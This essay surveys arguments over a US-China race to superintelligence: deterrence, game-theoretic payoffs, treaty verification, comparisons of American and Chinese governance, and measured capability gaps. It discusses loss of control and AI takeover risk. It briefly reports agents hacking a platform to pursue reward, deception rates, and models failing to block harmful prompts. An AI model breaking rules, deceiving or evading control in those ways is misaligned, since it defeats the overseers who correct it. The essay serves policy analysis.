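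Another reader of the essay similarly said that both camps may agree that permanent authoritarianism is likely if humans keep control of AI, and disagree only about whether humans will. Tegmark answered that even someone who fears tyranny far more than extinction would be crazy to build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it. He thought both countries could keep improving AI they know how to control, while nuclear deterrence prevented either from conquering the other. That answer works only if China also stops at AI it can control.

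Tegmark calls such systems tool AI, meaning AI that people can control and that helps them with specific goals. He wants each country to set safety standards for it out of self-interest, as countries already do for drugs and aircraft. AGI would stay off the market until a developer could show with quantitative evidence that it was safe. The standards would also cover the development of potentially uncontrollable systems. The United States and China could later harmonise their rules and press other countries to adopt them. Readers objected that "tool AI" was only a new name for controllable AI, and that a harmless assistant could write the code for a dangerous system if someone asked. Tegmark replied that reasonable standards would ban such unrestricted assistants.

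Amodei later supported letting governments block dangerous models, which brought him closer to Tegmark on regulation. They still disagreed about whether democracies should keep building more powerful systems quickly before anyone can guarantee control of them.

### Dangers that grow with the prize

Tegmark's conclusion depends on his pessimism about alignment. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) try to reach a similar conclusion without relying on it. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive strategic advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. They argue that anyone who believes both premises should expect a race to be extremely dangerous.

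They argue that the advantage would have to come from a sudden leap, because rivals could keep pace with gradual progress or intervene before it became decisive. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since no country could dominate a state that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. But a project that seemed likely to remove China's ability to retaliate would look to Beijing like a threat to its survival. Beijing might then strike American data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, hoping the war would stay limited.

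Katzke and Futerman consider three ways in which the United States might escape this danger:

- China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either.
- The United States might hide its progress, but this would be difficult because a large project needs so much electricity, equipment and staff.
- China might expect to win, but then the race would be close, and the United States would not have the long lead that was supposed to give it time for safety.

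The American project also helps China keep up if Chinese spies can steal its models, and gives China more reason to attack if they cannot.

The same premises make loss of control more dangerous. An AI that could overpower the world's armed forces would be a mortal threat to its makers if it escaped their control. A sudden leap would also leave them little time to develop new safeguards, and the old ones might not work on a much more capable system. Even if the makers kept control, the few people in charge of the system might be able to overturn their own country's democracy.

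A racing state would have to avoid all three dangers to get what it was racing for. If each had an independent 5% chance of ruining the outcome, the state would succeed about 86% of the time. At 20% each it would succeed 51% of the time, and at 50% each only 12.5%. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, so their argument shows that anyone who believes the prize is greater should also believe the dangers are greater, but not that the dangers outweigh the prize. They also distinguish a race to superintelligence from ordinary efforts to stay ahead in technology, which they think the United States can continue.

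### Nuclear weapons and the fear of defeat

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a rival would attack, though war is one of the three risks they identify, alongside being overtaken and loss of control. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. They may also be unable to destroy a rival's programme, and China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either starting a war over research that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues still think an attack is possible, particularly if one side could see that the other's AI was improving itself very rapidly. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and an AI race would add to the existing tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

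The claim that the winner would have such power over a nuclear-armed rival is also disputed. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that it would not. To cancel nuclear deterrence, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed nearly all of its enemy's weapons or a near-perfect defence against those that survived. In a first strike, the attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could test beforehand, and the defender could add decoys.

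Fearon argues that cyberattacks would not solve the attacker's problem, because states can isolate their nuclear systems from outside networks more thoroughly and most damage to communications would be temporary. A perfect missile shield would not be enough either, since a desperate state could smuggle bombs into the other country or hide them on the seabed. He cites North Korea to show how nuclear weapons protect a weak state. It has 7% of the US population and a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion.

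If Fearon is right, the entente strategy loses much of its military purpose. A China that built superintelligence first could not conquer the United States, and an American-led coalition could not use its superiority to force terms on Beijing. A Chinese lead would be less disastrous, so *vA* in the formula would rise and the advance would justify less risk. The change would be smaller for someone who worries mainly about repression inside China, because American nuclear weapons do not protect Chinese dissidents. Fearon also accepts that AI could help a state seize less vital territory. Better targeting could help China disable American forces in the Western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

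Katzke and Futerman's argument would also lose a premise if superintelligence could not defeat nuclear deterrence, because Beijing would then have much less reason to attack an American project. Their advice against racing would still hold, because the main reason to race would disappear along with the main reason for war. Fearon's objection applies much less to the danger of losing control. He says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security by acting on their own, and most of the obstacles he describes are ones a state would face in trying to disarm another state. An AI that turned against its makers might not face them.

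Rendall and colleagues reply that people trying to judge whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. This is as much a reason to doubt Aschenbrenner's prediction of overwhelming military superiority as it is to doubt Fearon's confidence.

Leaders may also act on a mistaken belief. In the same volume as Fearon, Karl Mueller argues that leaders' expectations about AI matter more for stability than what it can really do. If Fearon is right and leaders do not believe him, a race could cause a war over an advantage that no country could have obtained. Mueller adds that China might prefer to let the Americans reach AGI first, then steal the results and put them to use faster, in which case an attack would be counterproductive.

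Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when states are unsure what their rivals can do. A faster and more open race could therefore be safer. But racing countries have strong reasons to keep their progress secret, so a faster race may lack the openness her argument requires.

### Alignment and the use of a lead

Someone who accepts Fearon's view of war can still think that a race would defeat itself through loss of control. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also cite a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as evidence that AI systems can knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward. Both make it harder to assume that the winner of a race would keep control of superintelligence, though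 neither shows how likely humans are to lose control.

Supporters of racing reply that faster progress also helps safety research, because researchers need advanced systems to study and those systems could eventually do much of the research themselves. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede part of this but point out that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it. A large share of safety research also consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, and a failed test is of little use to a developer that cannot stop without falling behind.

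Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that alignment would remove only one of the five catastrophic risks on their list. People could still misuse an AI that obeyed them perfectly, states could start preventive wars, rapid change could overwhelm one institution after another, and competition could lead people to hand over power to AI gradually. Political agreements and new institutions take time, particularly in democracies, and better software does not necessarily speed them up.

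These objections are weaker against a country that has a long lead and uses some of it to pause for safety. Suppose that hurrying adds six percentage points to the chance of loss of control, and a later pause removes four of them. The remaining two points are below the break-even risk of 4.4 points in the earlier worked example. Without the pause, all six points would remain, which is more than the break-even risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as acting mainly to reach AGI before others, so a country that gave up part of its lead for safety would no longer fit their definition very well.

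Rendall and colleagues doubt that Aschenbrenner's version of this plan would work. The United States would first have to reach superintelligence without provoking an attack. It would then have to frighten China into accepting a safety regime, or disarm it without unacceptable losses. The American government would also have to care about safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign of that in the Trump administration. A different administration could remove that last doubt. If alignment turns out to be fairly easy, the plan could succeed with a short pause or none, and the case that racing defeats itself would rest mostly on the risks of war and the abuse of power.

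A lead long enough for a pause may also be hard to get. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that the leader might need to be many generations of AI ahead to dominate its rivals, and a competitor that can steal models will never be that far behind. They say that in 2025 AI companies' security was generally at the second or third of five levels, and that only the fifth would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Poor security would therefore shorten both the leader's military advantage and the time it has to work on safety.

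### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman see the choice between racing and holding back as a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. Each side would rather hold back if the other does, and would race only because it feared that the other was racing. Mutual restraint and a race are both stable outcomes, but both sides prefer restraint. Many people who accept the dangers of a race still think it is unavoidable, because they see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does.

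The table gives one side's payoffs, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The first column of numbers shows how Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the view they oppose.

| Outcome for one side | Prisoner's dilemma | Katzke and Futerman | *Against racing to AGI*, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

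The numbers are illustrative, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into anything except their order. But they show how much a side would need to trust its rival for holding back to be the better choice. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better if *p* is above one ninth, or about 11%. With the final payoffs in *Against racing to AGI*, *p* must be above one third. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whatever the value of *p*.

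Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum adjust the payoffs in three steps. They first lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of the catastrophic risks, then lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because victory might not bring domination. At that point racing alone is worth the same as mutual restraint, so a state still never does worse by racing. Holding back becomes the better reply to a rival's restraint only when they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation. In their version, the dangers of a race therefore produce a trust dilemma only if the two countries also gain something from working together.

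Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which a state would build superintelligence despite the risk. In their example, the United States is about to build it and expects a 10% chance of losing control. If the United States holds back, it expects a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It therefore builds, because a 10% chance of disaster is better than a 20% chance. An agreement that brought the chance of China building superintelligence below 10% would reverse the decision.

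A modest change in the values assigned to the outcomes would have the same effect. The figures here assume that China would also have a 10% chance of losing control, and that having no superintelligence is as good as having a controlled American one. If a controlled Chinese superintelligence were worth half as much, building would have an expected value of 0.90 and holding back 0.89. If it were worth more than about 0.56 times as much, holding back would be better even without an agreement.

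### When only one side holds back

A state that holds back alone gets the worst payoff in every column of the table. A reader raised this problem with Tegmark, asking what the United States should do if China's leaders really did want AGI as quickly as possible. The reader saw only two options, trying to get there first or hoping that China changed its mind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no stand on whether a state should race if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They consider that case unrealistic, because no country is bound to race and a state's own choice affects its rival's.

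That influence could determine whether the United States does better by racing or holding back. Suppose China has a 20% chance of holding back if the United States races. Under their final payoffs, racing is then worth 1.4 to the United States. Holding back would be worth only 1 if it left that chance unchanged, but it would be the better choice if it raised the chance above 28%. The case for holding back first therefore depends on evidence that China would respond, which the payoffs alone don't provide.

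An agreement would make the choice easier if each side could check that the other was complying. Inspectors must see enough to confirm compliance without learning military secrets, which is hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and it is used throughout the economy. Katzke and Futerman concede that both are true of AI in general, but they think a project to build superintelligence would be easier to monitor because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and checks built into chips could provide further evidence. The checks would not have to be perfect, because in a trust dilemma each side needs only moderate confidence that the other will cooperate.

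Katzke and Futerman base this analysis partly on the work of Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who are more pessimistic. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where adequate inspections would expose too many military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI systems visibly different from civilian ones. But American companies develop frontier AI as a commercial product, so enforcing a treaty against superintelligence would require distinguishing a forbidden training run from a very large commercial one. Satellites can locate a data centre but can't show what its chips are computing.

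Monitoring may also become harder over time. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. An agreement based on counting large data centres might therefore last for years but not indefinitely. That could still be long enough to make progress on alignment, which supporters of a long American lead also want time for.

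If a state cheated, the others would need a way to respond. Katzke and Futerman think fear of the resulting conflict may be enough to prevent cheating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think enforcement would need to be very strong and suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point, though they admit concrete proposals are scarce. They also consider a plan by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in which states deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. If data centres became well protected against sabotage and cyberattacks, only missile strikes would be left, and a mistaken belief about what was happening inside a data centre could start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether the plan is worth pursuing.

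Rival countries can cooperate on alignment without either slowing down. No country benefits if its rival loses control of superintelligence, so Rendall and colleagues recommend that countries share what they learn about alignment. The United States did something similar during the Cold War when it gave the Soviet Union information about locks that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing alignment methods could lower *m* without a treaty, whichever country led. A lower *m* would also make it matter more which country led, because humans would be more likely to keep control.

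## The case that an American lead is not clearly better than a Chinese one

The argument for keeping America ahead depends on an American-led future being better than a Chinese-led one. Some people who agree that the winner may matter a great deal are not sure that an American-led one would be better.

In April 2025, Tomás B., a citizen of neither the United States nor China, published *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* on LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss the dangers of AI. Tomás B. accepts for the sake of argument that AGI will serve the national interest of the great power that builds it, and asks what life would be like for a non-citizen under an American AGI and under a Chinese one.

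One commenter argued that most people who make the case for America are American citizens or could become citizens, and that a democracy gives such people a say in the future. That is a good reason for an American to prefer that America lead, but most Nigerians and Brazilians can't vote in American elections. Those elections help them only if American voters would treat foreigners better than Chinese officials would.

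Another commenter found American ideals more attractive but thought they might be riskier for outsiders, because Americans tend to regard democracy as right for everyone. A Chinese AI might leave foreigners to their own philosophies, so an American AI might be more likely to bring the whole world under one power.

Outsiders also have reason to doubt what each country offers them. Amodei's coalition would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. In July 2026 Xi Jinping, China's leader, offered to help other countries develop AI, while Chinese regulators were reportedly discussing whether to restrict foreign access to the best Chinese models, according to *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026).

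### A party that fears for its power

In June 2026 another LessWrong writer published an essay asking whether a Chinese victory in the AI race would be much worse. The writer expected China to lose but had come to doubt that its victory would be such a disaster after hearing an interview with Victor Shih, a specialist in Chinese elite politics at the University of California, San Diego.

In his May 2025 interview with Patel, *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*, Shih pointed to a Davos speech by Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier who oversees science and technology. By Shih's account, Ding said that China should invest in AI but could not go all out without knowing what the brakes were. Shih thinks party leaders are afraid that somebody, perhaps even a party insider, will use AI to take power from them. He expects them to place people in every government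 agency and company that uses advanced AI, with the job of stopping it if necessary. He is "all but certain" that DeepSeek already has such a person or team, because every major Chinese internet company does.

The essayist concluded that the Chinese Communist Party's worst trait, its obsession with keeping power, might help prevent a loss of control over AI. The Party should see an AI that nobody can control as a rival, and it already has people in place to intervene. An American government might be reluctant to interfere with private companies until there was a public outcry.

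As further evidence, the essayist noted that China had turned down Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington allowed their sale, and had publicised court rulings that protect workers from being replaced by AI. Both choices slow China's AI companies, even though those companies are behind. American developers ignored a 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month halt. But the essayist acknowledged that China may have refused the chips to protect its own chip industry. The refusal shows that Beijing will give up some speed for other goals, but it does not show that Beijing fears losing control of AI.

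Shih's account supports a narrower conclusion than the essayist's. When Patel asked what would make officials shut an AI down, Shih's example was one that spread material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than censors could remove it. Censors might not notice a misaligned system that was quietly copying itself to other computers. Shih also expects the Party to invest heavily in AI, and says that Xi personally wants to win the competition with the United States.

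Fear of losing power could make the Party less careful. A commenter on the April 2025 post suggested that autocrats would restrict superintelligence because they fear any opposition. Another replied that if the Party thought superintelligence would help it keep power, it would make building it a top priority, and noted that the Soviet Union took large risks with its biological weapons programme. Both predictions assume that party leaders want to keep power, but they differ on whether leaders would see superintelligence mainly as a threat to that power or as a way to keep it, which could depend on what their advisers told them.

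By mid-2026 the evidence on China's caution about AI was mixed. Xi said in July that AI must always remain under human control, and The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers describe. But ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, also from July, noted that Chinese companies had just released two strong open-weight models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, apparently without close official scrutiny. Three of its contributors gave estimates of 20%, 35% and 45% for the chance that China would let a company release a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos with minimal intervention. One contributor worried that everyone with the expertise to brief the government also had a stake in the race. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, thought Beijing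 had not yet decided how to balance openness against control (*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, 2026).

Even if Shih's argument is right, it changes the ranking only for some people. In the notation used earlier, an authoritarian lead is better if *vA* / *vD* is greater than (1 − *mD*) / (1 − *mA*). If the chance of loss of control is 20% under an American lead, then even if the Party removed that risk completely, a Chinese lead would be better only if a Chinese-led future in which humans keep control were worth more than 80% as much as an American-led one. But if the chance is 90% under an American lead and the Party's restrictions would lower it to 70%, humans would be three times as likely to keep control under China, and the Chinese-led future would need to be worth only more than a third as much. The argument therefore matters most to people who are very pessimistic about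 alignment. The essayist was addressing them, and asked whether China should lead if rogue superintelligence is far more likely than a controllable one.

### Whether anyone would report the danger

A brake is useful only if the person in charge of it learns of the danger and dares to act. The essayist also raised this objection, citing Chernobyl. Officials in authoritarian systems often ignore a problem or fix it superficially because they don't want to be seen as troublemakers. A Chinese engineer who discovered that a model was deceiving its developers would probably be punished for telling the public, so the engineer would have to tell the Party privately and hope that someone there understood the warning.

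Shih's description of Chinese politics strengthens the objection. He says a lot of expertise reaches the top, but Xi now makes most decisions in small groups where almost everyone is junior to him and nobody dares to disagree. Shih also thinks the Party will accept a worse policy, even one that causes deaths, if the better policy would reduce its power. If stopping a dangerous project would weaken the Party against America or give independent scientists more influence, the Party might keep the project going for the same reason.

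In the United States, an employee can go to journalists, courts or members of Congress. Erich Grunewald, replying to Tomás B., argued that secrecy and censorship would make the world less likely to hear about accidents and reckless decisions in China, and cited the CCP's suppression of information about the origins of COVID-19. Another commenter objected that leading AI companies publish little wherever they are. That is a fair point about research papers, but it does not address whistleblowers, who matter most when a company is hiding something. Publicity also has to come in time, and the essayist worried that American politicians might feel able to intervene only after a dangerous system had escaped.

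China also seems to have fewer people working on the dangers of superintelligence. Jackson Wagner, another commenter on the April 2025 post, asked where to find Chinese counterparts to METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or Chinese companies with safety plans as detailed as Anthropic's. In reply, Mitchell Porter quoted a May 2024 report by Concordia AI, which counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of frontier AI and identified 11 main research groups. So China had a real field of AI safety research by then, but the count doesn't show whether it was smaller than the American one.

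A large research community helps only if people with power listen to it. According to a commenter on an essay discussed below, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that he had met a member of China's Politburo who took the risk of an AI takeover very seriously, and that he thought China was more likely than the United States to act. One private conversation is weak evidence, but concern among China's leaders could make up for having fewer specialists.

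Published tests of models don't settle which country's lead would be better. In Cisco's tests, DeepSeek R1 blocked none of the harmful prompts, while OpenAI's GPT-4o failed to block 86% of them. In a more recent comparison cited by the essayist, the Chinese model GLM-5 had a deception rate of 14.5%, against about 47% and 59% for two open-weight OpenAI models. These tests measure how particular models behave, and are weak evidence of whether their developers could control a far more capable one.

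In *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win the AI race?*, a forum post about existential risk, Shih would not bet on the United States to "hit the big red button". One commenter replied that people who prefer an American victory mainly fear that Chinese control would make the future much less valuable, not that it would make an AI takeover more likely. Someone can therefore accept Shih's argument and still want America to lead, if the future would be sufficiently better under American control.

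### Who would share the wealth

If AI does most of the work, governments may have to decide how to divide the proceeds. The essayist suggested judging governments by how they divide wealth today, and expected AI in America to entrench an oligarchy. One commenter on Tomás B.'s post thought the CCP would divide the proceeds more fairly, because it keeps its capitalists under control, whereas American productivity gains have gone mainly to the very rich.

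Wagner replied that Xi has campaigned against inequality but also opposes what he calls "welfarism", meaning generous benefits that might make people lazy. In recessions, his government has usually put money into strategic industries and done little to help households spend more. Wagner also thought that American politics could change quickly if AI made millions of voters poorer.

Voters would have a further advantage once the economy no longer needed their labour. A government that depends on its workers has a reason to keep them healthy and content, but that reason disappears if machines do the work. Citizens who could vote would still have some hold over the government. This favours democracy only for people who have the vote, since foreigners would depend on the generosity of a country that owed them nothing. The essayist slightly preferred American companies to manage the abundance,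 but called this a choice between two bad options.

### Conduct abroad and world opinion

Anthropic's case against the CCP relies partly on how China already uses AI for repression. One essayist replied that this favours America only if America uses AI more responsibly, and listed cases of America using AI to fight wars the essayist considered illegal and to hack foreign governments and companies. As a citizen of an American ally, the essayist still leaned towards an American victory, but could see why many people elsewhere would not.

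In *China Derangement Syndrome*, Panickssery distinguishes several things that losing to China might mean. China might overthrow Western governments, grow so rich and admired that other countries copied its system, or merely become strong enough that nobody could overthrow the CCP. Panickssery thinks that China is not an aggressive nation and that the fear of conquest is therefore unfounded. If so, many people outside China would have less to lose from a Chinese victory than Chinese dissidents would.

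But a country's past restraint may reflect limited power. The United States has had more opportunity to intervene around the world, so comparing the two records cannot show what China would do with overwhelming superiority. How a government treats its own people may be a better guide in that case, because a state that controlled the world would govern foreigners too. Wagner thought that the police state in Xinjiang went beyond anything the United States had done to its own citizens. How much weight outsiders should give Xinjiang, relative to foreign policy, therefore depends on how likely they think the winner is to rule them.

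The essayist also cited Gallup's finding that both countries have negative net approval around the world, and took it to mean that most people would be uncomfortable with either winning. Ray, Vigers and Ritter report the original figures in *China Edges Past U.S. in Global Approval Ratings*, using surveys from more than 130 countries in 2025. Median approval was 36% for China's leadership and 31% for America's. Net approval, the share who approve minus the share who disapprove, was −1 for China and −15 for the United States. In 45% of countries, more people disapproved than approved of each power.

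The figures support the essayist's general point but not the claim about most people. China's rating was almost neutral, and a median across countries counts a small country as much as a large one. In addition, Gallup asked about current leadership, not who should control superintelligence. American approval had been 39% a year earlier, and since the mid-2000s has ranged from 30% under Trump to 49% under Barack Obama.

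Opinion then moved further towards China. Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (2026) surveyed 42,151 people in 36 countries between February and May 2026. People in most of these countries viewed China more favourably than the United States. In 17 middle-income countries, a median of 75% said that the United States interferes in other countries' affairs a great deal or a fair amount, and 45% said the same of China.

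The United States still did better on respect for its own people's freedoms, but its advantage was shrinking. In Sweden, the share who thought the American government respected personal freedoms fell from 61% in 2021 to 27%. Experience with a nearby power seems to matter too. India, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea were among the six countries that preferred the United States, while Canada and Mexico preferred China. The surveys show that many outsiders share Tomás B.'s doubts, but we can't judge from popular opinion whether those doubts are correct.

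### Moral progress

OscarD (2025) replies to those who doubt that an American lead is clearly better in *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum. OscarD concedes that life under a victorious CCP might be fairly pleasant, then asks how much better it might have been otherwise.

OscarD expects average welfare to be fairly high under a Chinese lead. Governments repress people partly because they fear revolt, and a party with superintelligence might have little left to fear. Scott Alexander made a similar argument earlier in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, writing that Xi put Uyghurs in camps because he feared they would rebel. Superintelligence might also help a planned economy avoid disasters like the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward. OscarD is not confident about this, since entrenched dictatorships have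 rarely relaxed their control and free speech may matter little if it cannot change anything.

The larger loss would come from slower moral progress. In recent centuries people have come to care more about peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals, and OscarD thinks most of these changes began in the West. People may have more to learn, perhaps about what humans owe to animals or digital minds. A society where people can argue freely is more likely to learn it than one where a few leaders decide what is true. Over a very long future, the difference between a "pretty good" civilisation and an excellent one could be enormous.

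As a rough illustration, suppose an excellent future is worth 100 and a merely pleasant one is worth 1. If a democratic lead has a 10% chance of producing the excellent future and an authoritarian lead has a 2% chance, their average values are 10.9 and about 3. An authoritarian lead is then worth about 27% as much as a democratic one, although nobody suffers in either case. Using that figure in the earlier worked example would raise the break-even risk from 4.4 to about 6.8 percentage points. If the two countries were equally likely to reach the excellent future, the break-even risk would be zero. The argument depends on the ratio between the two chances, which nobody knows how to estimate.

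OscarD claims no special expertise on China and is unsure how large the American advantage is. Other contributors questioned whether there is one. Wei Dai pointed out that the West also has more people who believe in eternal divine punishment, and leaned slightly towards a Chinese-led future. David Althaus responded with a survey in which about 16 to 19% of Chinese respondents consistently supported unbearable, everlasting punishment for some people, compared with 10 to 14% of Americans. Dai suspected that careless answers had distorted the Chinese results. The difference is small, and the survey measured the views of ordinary people, who would not make the decisions in a dictatorship.

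Another contributor objected that Chinese leaders have changed their worldview several times in a century, so nobody should assume that today's party doctrine will last. OscarD answered that superintelligence might let rulers lock in their values. Past changes would then be a poor guide to the future, and the views of whoever held power when that happened would matter much more.

### Leaders and institutions

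Many of these arguments compare one country's institutions with the other's leaders. A commenter on Tomás B.'s post noticed that one defender of America praised the American people's values but criticised the conduct of China's rulers. The commenter saw no clear winner between Trump and Xi, and thought America's best advantage was that someone else would replace Trump within four years.

Shih thinks Xi is probably better prepared for policy decisions than recent American leaders, because Chinese experts talk to the top leadership constantly. Patel replied that the American system can, at least in theory, survive a leader who isn't up to the job. Both can be right, since Xi may be the more diligent ruler even though China has no reliable way to remove him if he makes a terrible mistake.

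The value of an election depends on whether it comes before one country locks in its power. The next American presidential election is in November 2028, and the winner will take office in January 2029. If the lock-in happens before then, the character of current officeholders will matter more than the voters' right to replace them. If the critical period comes in the 2030s, Americans will have had at least one chance to change course, provided elections still constrain the government. The essayist doubted that a new president would help foreigners much, because American foreign policy changes less between administrations than Americans suppose.

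Culture is a poor basis for comparing the two countries. Taiwan shares much of China's cultural heritage, yet OscarD rates it above the mainland on liberalism and moral innovation. A commenter on the April 2025 post cited Christian Welzel's study of survey data from 87 countries, in which the gap between Asian and Western support for personal freedom disappeared after he accounted for education and access to knowledge. This weakens any claim that Chinese people would build a worse future because of their culture, but the objection to one-party rule still stands, since the Party can ignore what its citizens want.

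### Facts and values

Most of the disagreement is about facts, though some of them are hard to discover before it is too late. People disagree about whether the Party would recognise a loss of control in time, whether it would use superior power to conquer other countries, and whether free debate produces moral progress. They also disagree about which country is more likely to produce the worst outcomes. One contributor to the EA Forum discussion thought the outcomes of an American-led future would vary more, and so carry a greater risk of extremes, while a commenter on LessWrong said the same of a Chinese-led one.

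Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on what would happen. One commenter considered a fair distribution of wealth at least 100 times as important as American free speech. OscarD judged both futures mainly by people's welfare and acknowledged that the Chinese one would look considerably worse to someone who values democracy or human rights for their own sake. An American may reasonably give extra weight to fellow citizens, but a person from a third country has no reason to do the same. People also differ on how much the distant future should count, and slower moral progress is a much smaller loss to anyone who cares mainly about the next few generations.

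Arepo, a contributor to the EA Forum discussion, suggested that the Chinese government might be worse for people's welfare than most liberal democracies, but that raising global tensions to stop it from winning the AI race might still do more harm than good.

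## Whether American advances lengthen the American lead

When an American company trains a more powerful model, Chinese developers may match it after the usual delay, leaving the American lead unchanged, or they may fall further behind. Which of these happens determines *dq*, the amount by which an advance raises the chance of a democratic lead.

### The gap in months

Evaluators usually measure the gap as the time between the release of a new Chinese model and the earlier release of an American model that performed about as well. Epoch AI compares models' scores on its capabilities index, which combines the results of many tests. It found that the gap averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, and varied between four and 14 months.

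CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses a method from educational testing, treating AI models as students and test problems as exam questions. It estimates every model's ability and every problem's difficulty together. A model with ability θ has a 1 / (1 + exp(δ − θ)) chance of solving a problem with difficulty δ. CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success.

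In April 2026 the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5 had about 14 times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given problem. If DeepSeek had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance. DeepSeek performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

The gap then seemed to narrow. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a Chinese model from June 2026 comparable to an American one from December 2025. Clark's *Open vs closed gaps; Kimi K3; Demis’ big policy plan* (2026) quotes similar results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models' hacking ability. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* judged it at least four months behind.

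| Measurement | Models behind the frontier | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese models | 7 on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | Best open-weight models from any country | 4 on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 overall, 4 for hacking |
| AISI, quoted by Clark | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 for hacking |
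| Mowshowitz, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | At least 4, with a median guess of 6 |

By late November, however, Ahmed (2026) had reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

### Why the estimates disagree

The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results implied that V4 Pro was about two months behind. In CAISI's tests, it almost matched GPT-5.5 on three mathematics contests, where both models scored at least 95%. But on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Strong models all score near the top on easy tests, and developers can't train for questions they have never seen.

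CAISI chose its tests before it knew the results, but it is part of a government that wants American AI to dominate. The Decoder suspects CAISI of a political agenda and notes that independent measurements show a roughly constant gap, while CAISI's show a widening one. The two sets of figures differ more in the trend than in the size of the gap.

The gap also depends on the date of the comparison, because models improve in jumps as companies release new ones. When Kimi K3 came out, it beat the best American models in a test of designing web pages and other front-end software, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* put the gap at a couple of weeks and quoted a researcher who thought China had caught up. By September OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra, which scored 53 to Kimi K3's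 44 on the index in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs Kimi K3*.

Kimi K3 was also much weaker at some tasks than at others. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in which Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average and the best American models completed 28.5. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best models did so for about 20 of them.

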